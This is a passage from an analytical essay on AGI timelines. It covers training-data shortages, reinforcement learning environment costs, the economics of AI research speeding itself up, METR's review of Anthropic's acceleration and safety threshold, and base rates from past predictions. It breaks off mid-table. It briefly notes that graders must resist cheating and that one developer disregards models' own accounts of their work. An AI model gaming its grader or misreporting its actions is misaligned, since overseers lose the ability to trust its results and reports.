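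It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or accounting from video. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that first trained on text and images together, and then needed further practice only on text to bring out visual reasoning. That is good evidence that skills transfer from text to images, but to make up for a shortage of text, skills learned from images or video would have to transfer to text.

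Private text is about as plentiful as public text. Social networks and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, but training on this text would violate users' privacy, and competing companies control it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even using all the private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

Publishers have started to charge AI companies for their text. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, that News Corp has licensing deals worth around $400 million, and that Reddit receives about $60 million a year. These are small sums for companies that spend tens of billions on chips. Paying people to write new text would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing full-time could produce 70 trillion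 words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. Training on this text risks model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of the last and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

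Model collapse happens because rare information disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and each new model trains only on a million documents written by its predecessor. There is about a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the fact, in which case the new model never learns it and can't pass it on.

Experiments have found that mixing in human text and keeping the data diverse both reduce the damage from training on synthetic text. Checking the synthetic data helps even more. If a model writes a thousand proofs and a proof checker rejects the wrong ones, the surviving proofs may be better training data than anything the model trained on before. DeepSeek filters mass-produced web pages out of its training data to lower the risk of collapse.

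The evidence on rewriting existing text is mixed. Qin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which replacing about 30% of the data with rephrased text made training five to ten times faster. Their formula, however, predicts that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models with seven billion parameters or more. But they did the rewriting with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might add explanations that the original text lacked.

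Developers are already supplementing web text with other kinds of data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open training collection of about 21.6 terabytes, of which only a quarter is web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is worked reasoning, rewritten documents, code tasks, planning and games. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from collections that NVIDIA gives away, so even a newcomer can get trillions of tokens almost free.

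Synthetic text helps more with a shortage of text than with a shortage of information, because a model that rewrites web pages can't add facts that nobody recorded.

### Practice on tasks that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning creates new information by testing which of a model's attempts work. It now takes up much of the data industry's effort. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that it made up more than half of Scale AI's training work in February, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

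For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about the environments in which models practise. A simple website replica costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000, and each task adds $200 to $2,000. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

Tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard, because the model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Developers want a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. The marking must also be hard to cheat. The interviewees said checking quality is harder than finding experts.

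Running a model's attempts at a task costs as much as writing the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Their company sells expensive environments, so they benefit if customers accept this argument, but the arithmetic is reasonable. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a lower guess of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, and a reader replied that this was 10 to 100 times too low.

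Automation is reducing the human work involved. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot generates tasks automatically and runs them on lightweight virtual machines. It checks the final state of the machine, such as whether a database record changed, and ignores the model's account of what it did.

### When one attempt takes a week or a year

These methods work best on tasks where the model can fail thousands of times in private. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning a thousand copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. Ordering something from Amazon is easy to check, but Amazon blocks bots. He thinks this partly explains why computer use has improved more slowly than coding, and he expects AI to close that gap by building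 copies of websites. He sees no similar way to train AI to win an election or build a company.

The table gives a rough estimate, assuming that an agent produces 100 tokens a second throughout an attempt, at Erdil and colleagues' price, with 64 attempts running in parallel. The last column uses the guess by Redwood Research's reader that training takes on the order of 100 rounds, each of which can start only once the previous round's results are in.

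| Length of one attempt | Tokens per attempt | Cost of 64 attempts | Time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 360,000 | $350 | 4 days |
| A week | 60 million | $58,000 | 2 years |
| A year | 3.2 billion | $3 million | 100 years |

An AI company could afford $3 million for a few hundred important tasks, but it can't wait 100 years. Starting new attempts every day would give it daily results, though each result would come from a year-old model.

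A model learns even less from long attempts when they are marked only pass or fail, because it gets one mark whether it worked for an hour or a year. Luck also affects the result, so it takes about 1,600 attempts at each of two business strategies to tell reliably that one succeeds 55% of the time and the other 50%. A company can run those attempts overnight in a simulator, but it can't start 3,200 identical businesses.

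The table overstates the delay for work that takes a long time only because people are slow. For example, an agent may finish a person's week of programming in a day. The full delay applies to work that has to wait for outside events, such as a court case, a clinical trial or a product launch.

Records of people doing such work could replace some of the practice, but few exist. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that most of what AI needs for ordinary jobs was never published and sits in private files or in people's heads. He thinks present methods could automate most knowledge work if they had this data, so automation will go only as fast as the data is collected. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho argues that even a perfect record of one good decision doesn't show what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.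 Both expect spending on data to pass $100 billion, and willdepue expects this by 2030. Ho left OpenAI to sell scientific data, so his income depends on such spending.

Slator's *Data-for-AI Report* estimates that outside spending on AI data will be about $9.3 billion in 2026 and $21.5 billion in 2031. The 2026 figure is little more than 1% of what the four largest cloud companies plan to invest that year, so AI companies could pay for far more data if somebody could supply it.

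### Ways to learn from less feedback

Training models to do long tasks would take less data if they learned more from each attempt. A developer can train separate teacher models for different skills, then have them correct a single student model as it works, so that the student gets feedback throughout an attempt instead of one score at the end. DeepSeek and Moonshot both used this method in 2026, but it requires a teacher that already has the skill. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, but adds that public data on how it scales are limited.

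AI companies are also betting heavily that what models learn on many short tasks will carry over to longer ones. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons supports that bet for software, although outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from companies lengthening the practice tasks. Scale AI's head of reinforcement learning products told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but it has "fundamental limitations".

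Deployment could supply the missing experience at little extra cost. Customers already give AI systems millions of real assignments, and Patel points out that companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve these customers, which does little to improve the model. A million business customers could produce a million outcomes in a year, far more than the 1,600 needed to tell two similar strategies apart. The results would still take a year to arrive, and differences in customers' circumstances would make them hard to compare.

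Customers may also refuse to let AI developers keep their data. A reader of *A Stargate for Data* predicts that large companies will do so because the data is part of their advantage over competitors. Developers of coding tools can get user data more easily, and Barber and Denain name Cursor as a company that can turn it into training tasks. This is one more reason to expect software to stay ahead of other fields.

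### Which milestones would have to wait

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts two views of how much this matters. Tom Davidson thinks automated researchers would soon find a way to learn as efficiently as people, who need about 20 hours of practice to drive a car. They could then pick up most other skills from simulations and a little human data. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, thinks the necessary data don't exist yet. He suspects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, the first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and that such setbacks would lengthen a takeoff by several years.

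Davidson's view is more convincing for AI research, where feedback is quick and AI companies already employ the experts they need. Reed replies that research also involves judgement, coordination and running enormous computing clusters, which people take years to learn. That could delay full automation of AI research, but a shortage of data seems unlikely to move a forecast of superhuman AI researchers from 2027 into the 2040s.

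Reed's view fits broader milestones better. The shortage of public text now looks manageable, and so does training AI in skills that a company can simulate. Skills that depend on slow real-world results are harder to train, and the LEAP panel's definition of AGI includes many of them because it covers every non-physical occupation. If AI needed ten rounds of year-long feedback to match a good executive or trial lawyer, and companies began collecting it in 2027, they would finish in 2037. But human executives never get 1,600 attempts, so most of that delay would disappear if AI learned as much from a single year as they do.

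## Whether AI research speeds itself up or waits for computing power

Shortages of chips, money and data would matter much less if AI systems could do AI research themselves, because they might find ways to get more out of the chips and data that companies already have. In what forecasters call the software feedback loop, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, so they can improve the software again without more chips. Some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

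This dispute affects the forecast dates more than any other. If AI research strongly speeds itself up, someone who thinks AGI needs another 20 years of ordinary progress should still expect it around 2030. If AI researchers mostly wait for chips to run their experiments, progress will be only somewhat faster than before, and forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s remain plausible.

### When the loop speeds up

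Suppose AI does all the research and never runs short of chips for experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each doubling takes.

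Economists express this as a condition on the returns to research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if r is above 1, while they get longer and progress slows if r is below 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

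| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |

Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for frontier AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of time horizons uses 0.95 for the returns to experimental computing power. If research effort as a whole had the same returns, the loop would fall just short of accelerating, but a slightly higher figure would reverse that conclusion.

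*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides the loop into two paths. Better algorithms directly affect the search for further algorithms, and they also make AI more capable, which helps the search. The second path weakens if research runs short of human labour, data, or computing power for training, experiments or running the AI researchers. The returns condition does not account for these shortages.

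### A hundred times more researchers on the same chips

Most ideas in AI research fail, and researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out which ones work. The benefit of adding researchers therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A high σ means labour and experimental computing power are substitutes, so a company with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. A σ below 1 means they are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

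A standard formula for the speed of research is:

speed = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is research labour and E is computing power for experiments, both relative to today. Weighting them equally is an assumption. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The next table sets L to 100 and keeps E at 1, as if a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers and no new chips.

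| σ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (near-substitutes) | 30 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | None | None possible |

If researchers and experiments are strong complements, the first few extra researchers achieve almost as much as a hundred would, and a million would add almost nothing more. The cap depends on the weights as well as on σ. Reducing the weight on experiments from 50% to 30% would raise the cap from 2 to 3.3.

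Humans can be a bottleneck too, if some research tasks still need them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that if AI can do a share α of the tasks, a company with unlimited AI labour can do research at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times as fast as with humans alone, where σ here measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When tasks barely substitute for one another, automating half of them at most doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes research at most ten times as fast, because all the human staff can work on the remaining tenth. At σ = 0.5, those limits are 4 and 100. To raise the limit, the company has to automate more tasks, because running more copies of the same AI doesn't change it.

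### Two opposite estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI companies. Economists can infer σ from how companies respond to prices. Chips have become cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using much more computing power per researcher, the two look like substitutes.

In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu found that computing power and labour are strong substitutes, which would let AI research speed itself up without many more chips. In a second version, they accounted for researchers' frequent need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, which keep growing. If a company's research computing power grows a hundredfold but its largest models also take a hundred times as much computing power to train, it can run no more full-size experiments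 than before. With this change, σ, the measure of how easily labour can replace computing power, fell to about 0, which would mean that extra labour can't make up for a shortage of chips.

The formula therefore gives anything from a 30-fold speed-up to none at all, depending on what counts as an experiment. Both estimates rest on sparse data, especially for wages and research computing power, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to get better evidence. The true speed-up is probably between the two, because researchers can test many ideas on small models but can't assume that every result will hold for large ones.

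### Erdil's objections

Erdil rejected the software feedback loop in the April 2025 essay where he set out his revenue calculation. He gave three reasons to doubt that AI could speed up its own development before it had automated much of the economy.

He argues that people underrate how hard a researcher's job is to automate. It involves more than writing code and reasoning about results, and the other, messier tasks may be no easier to automate than other remote work. In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, by contrast, AI takes over research gradually, so progress speeds up well before research is fully automated. The limit on how much partial automation can speed up research supports both views, since automating half of the tasks gives a useful but not explosive speed-up.

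Erdil's second reason is that AI research also needs data and computing power for experiments. If a company multiplied its thinking by many orders of magnitude without much more of either, he expects the shortage would stop research from speeding itself up. In the Forethought essay on bottlenecks, Davidson responds to the point about computing power. He argues that economists' estimates of σ, which measures how easily labour and equipment can replace each other, are weak evidence about a sudden abundance of researchers, because they come mostly from ordinary industries where the ratio of labour to equipment has changed only modestly. He adds that AI researchers would be better as well as more numerous, so they could choose experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early, and concentrate on improvements that need few chips to test.

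Finally, Erdil doubts that "software efficiency" means what the models assume. If the important innovations work only at large scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips will run out of innovations it can use. But some large recent gains, such as those from agent software and better memory, came without a bigger training run. These gains weaken Erdil's point but don't refute it, because companies made them while their supply of chips was growing fast.

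Erdil called these arguments "not very strong", but he gave only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for several months while computing power no more than doubled. He put the chance at about 50% if his objections failed. Together, these estimates imply that he was about 80% confident that at least one objection was right, even though he considered them weak.

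### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

When Erdil wrote, nobody outside the AI companies could measure how much AI was helping them, but METR has since tried. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined training records, unreleased models' benchmark scores, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

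METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence on whether AI research speeds itself up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

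The estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. They matter to the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that Anthropic's own earlier figure of 1.7 left out the newest models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving itself.)

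METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

Most of this help comes from people working with AI rather than from AI working alone. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, quotes a researcher who said colleagues found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". By Anthropic's own count, Claude completed almost none of the company's research tasks from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training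 by itself, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR also looked for the bottlenecks that Erdil expects. It saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

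### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the most important claims, including the 80% estimate and the absence of bottlenecks, therefore rest largely on METR's judgement.

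The public estimate also depends on how the analyst treats the data. METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez reports that almost all were near 2. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did, in which case the comparison understates its recent gains.

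Toby Ord gets the same figure of 1.4 in a different way. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's old trend, worth roughly five months of progress, while the next model, the smaller Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above it. On Ord's reading, if AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

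Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced of it.

A similar acceleration has happened before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models. Another new training method could have sped up progress in late 2025. However, a single discovery or a burst of hiring better explains the start of the acceleration than its continuation for a year.

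METR's measure covers only tasks that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns messier work may not have sped up as much. The index can also miss progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests had not risen much faster than before, even though AI was solving famous problems that earlier models could not.

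The result still changed some well-informed people's minds. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts much earlier.

### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic has a safety threshold that commits it to stronger security and monitoring if AI doubles the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private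 report's indicators that progress was already 1.97 times as fast.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

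Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. The claim was partly a forecast, since Anthropic based it on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". McCandlish had also promised an Anthropic report analyzing the company's own pace.

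### What a 1.7-fold speed-up says about bottlenecks

METR's result doesn't yet show whether the feedback loop is strong or weak. In the research formula with equal weights, a 1.7-fold speed-up could come from a 2.6-fold increase in labour if labour and computing power are near-substitutes, in which case research could still become much faster. It could also come from a 5.7-fold increase in labour if the two are strong complements, which would mean the company is already close to the maximum twofold speed-up.

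The most enthusiastic reports from Anthropic's staff would support the pessimistic reading. If the best internal model had multiplied research labour by 12, as staff said, and progress was only 1.7 times as fast, σ would be about 0.45. The cap would then be less than 1.8, so even unlimited AI labour would add little. Anyone who cites the 12-fold figure as evidence that an explosion is approaching has to explain why so much extra labour has produced so little extra progress. The most likely explanation is that the figure is far too high.

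Erdil's side would find a speed-up of 3 or 4 times much harder to explain if Anthropic's supply of chips was growing no faster than before. METR ruled out an acceleration in training compute, but Anthropic's total computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers have had more chips for experiments each month. A software-only explosion would have to continue without that growth.

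### How much AI helps individual programmers

We could learn more about σ from the formula if we knew the true increase in labour. METR has the best controlled evidence on this. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

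By early 2026 the result had reversed. Programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. These figures correspond to speedups of roughly 1.2x and 1.04x, the range the AI Futures Project tested in its model. METR thought the figures were too low, and they predate the strongest models of 2026.

The earlier mistake about speed is a good reason to distrust staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also gave little weight to the later 12-fold figure, because staff had put little effort into answering informal polls and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

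*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay from the spring of 2026, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x a few months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all their AI tools but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely.

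Output data suggest a larger gain than the controlled trials do. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, any standard economic model implies that researchers have become more than twice as productive. For example, if researchers still spend a third of their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it, a common formula gives a twofold gain (8^(1/3) = 2). But AI-written code may be longer or less useful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

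Results on Anthropic's internal tests have improved even faster. In one test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. More efficient training code lets the same chips run more experiments, so it would directly ease the computing bottleneck. But a model that can speed up a test program 52-fold can't do the same for a company's real training system, because engineers have already spent years optimising it.

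### Whether AI can choose better experiments

Davidson's reply to the computing-power objection relies on AI researchers having the research taste to choose good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each one to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The human or AI researcher designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming. Every participant had the same limits on computing power and time, and the humans could not use AI to choose experiments.

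Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is the most direct evidence against a hard computing bottleneck, because choosing experiments 2.3 times as well is like having 2.3 times as many chips to run them. In the strong-complements case, 100 times the labour gave a speed-up of only 1.98, but making experiments 2.3 times as productive as well raises it to 4.5. If taste in experiments keeps improving, the cap on the speed-up keeps rising, even if σ never changes.

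The gain may be smaller in a real company. There were only eight tasks, with as few as two human attempts at each, and every task produced a scorable result within a fixed budget. Anthropic's own researchers also know their training systems far better than a recruit who has spent a day or two reading. The tasks do not test whether a model can choose experiments well when one takes months on thousands of chips, the case behind Whitfill and Wu's low estimate of σ.

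AI does worse at deciding what to research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and asked them to propose new work. It compared over 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They could usually find the directions that people later pursued, but were worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach.

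*IdeaTaste* partly measures how closely AI resembles human researchers, but a proposal that nobody pursued could still be excellent, and nobody ran the experiments. *TasteVal*'s tasks are therefore better evidence about how efficiently AI can improve a system once someone has set the goal, while *IdeaTaste* gives some reason to think that people will keep setting the research agenda for a while. OpenAI expects that to change soon. The Indian Express reports that the company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

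### What the loop does to the dates

The table shows when AGI would arrive if, at the end of 2026, it still needed a given number of years of progress at the pre-October 2025 rate. In the middle column, AI doubles the pace of progress, and bottlenecks stop it from rising further. In the last column, the pace starts at twice the old rate and keeps doubling every year.

| Years needed at the old rate | No speed-up | Pace stays at 2 times | Pace doubles every year |
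|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | End of 2031 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 10 | End of 2036 | End of 2031 | Early 2029 |
| 20 | End of 2046 | End of 2036 | End of 2029 |
| 40 | End of 2066 | End of 2046 | Late 2030 |

Erdil's forecast of 2045 is close to the third row. A capped doubling would bring it forward to the mid-2030s, and a strong loop to the end of this decade. With a strong loop, even an eightfold disagreement about how much progress AGI requires changes the date by only about two and a half years.

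A forecast in the 2040s therefore now requires AGI to be difficult and also requires AI's help with research to stay near its present level or fade, which it could. If growth in computing power halves after 2028, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model implies that the pace of progress would also halve. That would cancel out AI's help if that help were capped at doubling the pace. The table also assumes that faster AI research can deliver every kind of progress, which may not hold for skills that depend on slow real-world feedback.

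## What the record of past predictions shows

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every prediction whose date has passed was too early. Sceptics argue that since so many experts have been wrong about when it would arrive, anyone who expects it within a few years is probably wrong too.

This argument relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases (a reference class). It doesn't require a theory of how AI works, so it is a useful check on forecasts that do. But the base rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and most forecasts since 2022 have underestimated AI progress.

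### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

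Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon was predicting what would be technically possible, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. In the most extreme quotation, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Minsky predicts a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

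Other computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The last group was right, since no such machine existed by 2022.

Muehlhauser also found that most of the excitement about human-level AI came between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied specialist knowledge to narrow commercial tasks. The early record is therefore mainly one large mistake by the field's founders, which is weaker evidence than 70 years of repeated false alarms would be.

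### Always about 20 years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put its arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. They had expected this because people who forecast human-level AI never learn whether they were right.

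Predicting that AI will arrive in 20 years is convenient for a researcher. The date is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody can disprove the prediction during the researcher's career. The record does not support another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

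If people say "about 20 years" whatever the evidence, we learn very little from that answer. This problem affects today's late forecasts at least as much as the early ones. Erdil's median of 2045 was 20 years away when he published it, while the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is far outside the usual range. Erdil showed his calculations, though, so we should judge his forecast by those.

In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' expected wait for AI has shrunk by more than the time that passed. In 2016, their median date for machines that beat people at every task was 45 years away. By December 2024, eight years later, it was about 17 years away.

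The list of failed predictions is also biased, because until AGI exists, a prediction can fail only by being too early. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date, but not that they should expect a later one. They used the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved 14 years later, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date because it would take a new insight.

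### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every possible value of that chance was equally likely at the start. Under these assumptions, the probability that the sun rises tomorrow is the share of successes in the record after adding one success and one failure.

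To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year of research as a trial. AI research began as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there have been about 70 failures. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 1 in 72 today. The chance of at least one success in the next k years is:

k / (n + k + 1)

With n = 70, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only after another 71 years, in 2097. This is the simplest base-rate case for long timelines, but it still gives a 16% chance of AGI in the next 14 years, by 2040, and 25% in the next 24, by 2050.

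The rule has two serious faults. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, a forecast even more optimistic than Simon's. The answer also depends on the starting date. If the count starts in 2000, about when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, the chance rises to 34% by 2040 and 47% by 2050.

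### Counting research effort and computing power

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of Laplace's rule but replaced its unreasonable starting point. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and technologies that had transformed work. From these he estimated that the first year of research had a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 chance of producing AGI, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

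With that starting point, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(300 + n) instead of 1/(2 + n). It has fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 over 70 years, and AGI has about a 4% chance of arriving by 2040 and 6% by 2050. These low figures come almost entirely from Davidson's initial assumption that AGI would be very hard, rather than from the failure to build it so far. One of his reference classes gives more reason to expect AGI soon, since the 11 major scientific and technological advances he listed took a median of 75 years, and AI research has been going for 70. But that list contains only projects that succeeded.

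Davidson then questioned whether a trial should be a year. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research today should count for more. In one version, each 1% increase in the total research done so far is a trial. If that total grows 11% a year, each year contains about ten trials. In another version, each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run is a trial. The table shows Davidson's estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036.

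| What counts as a trial | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
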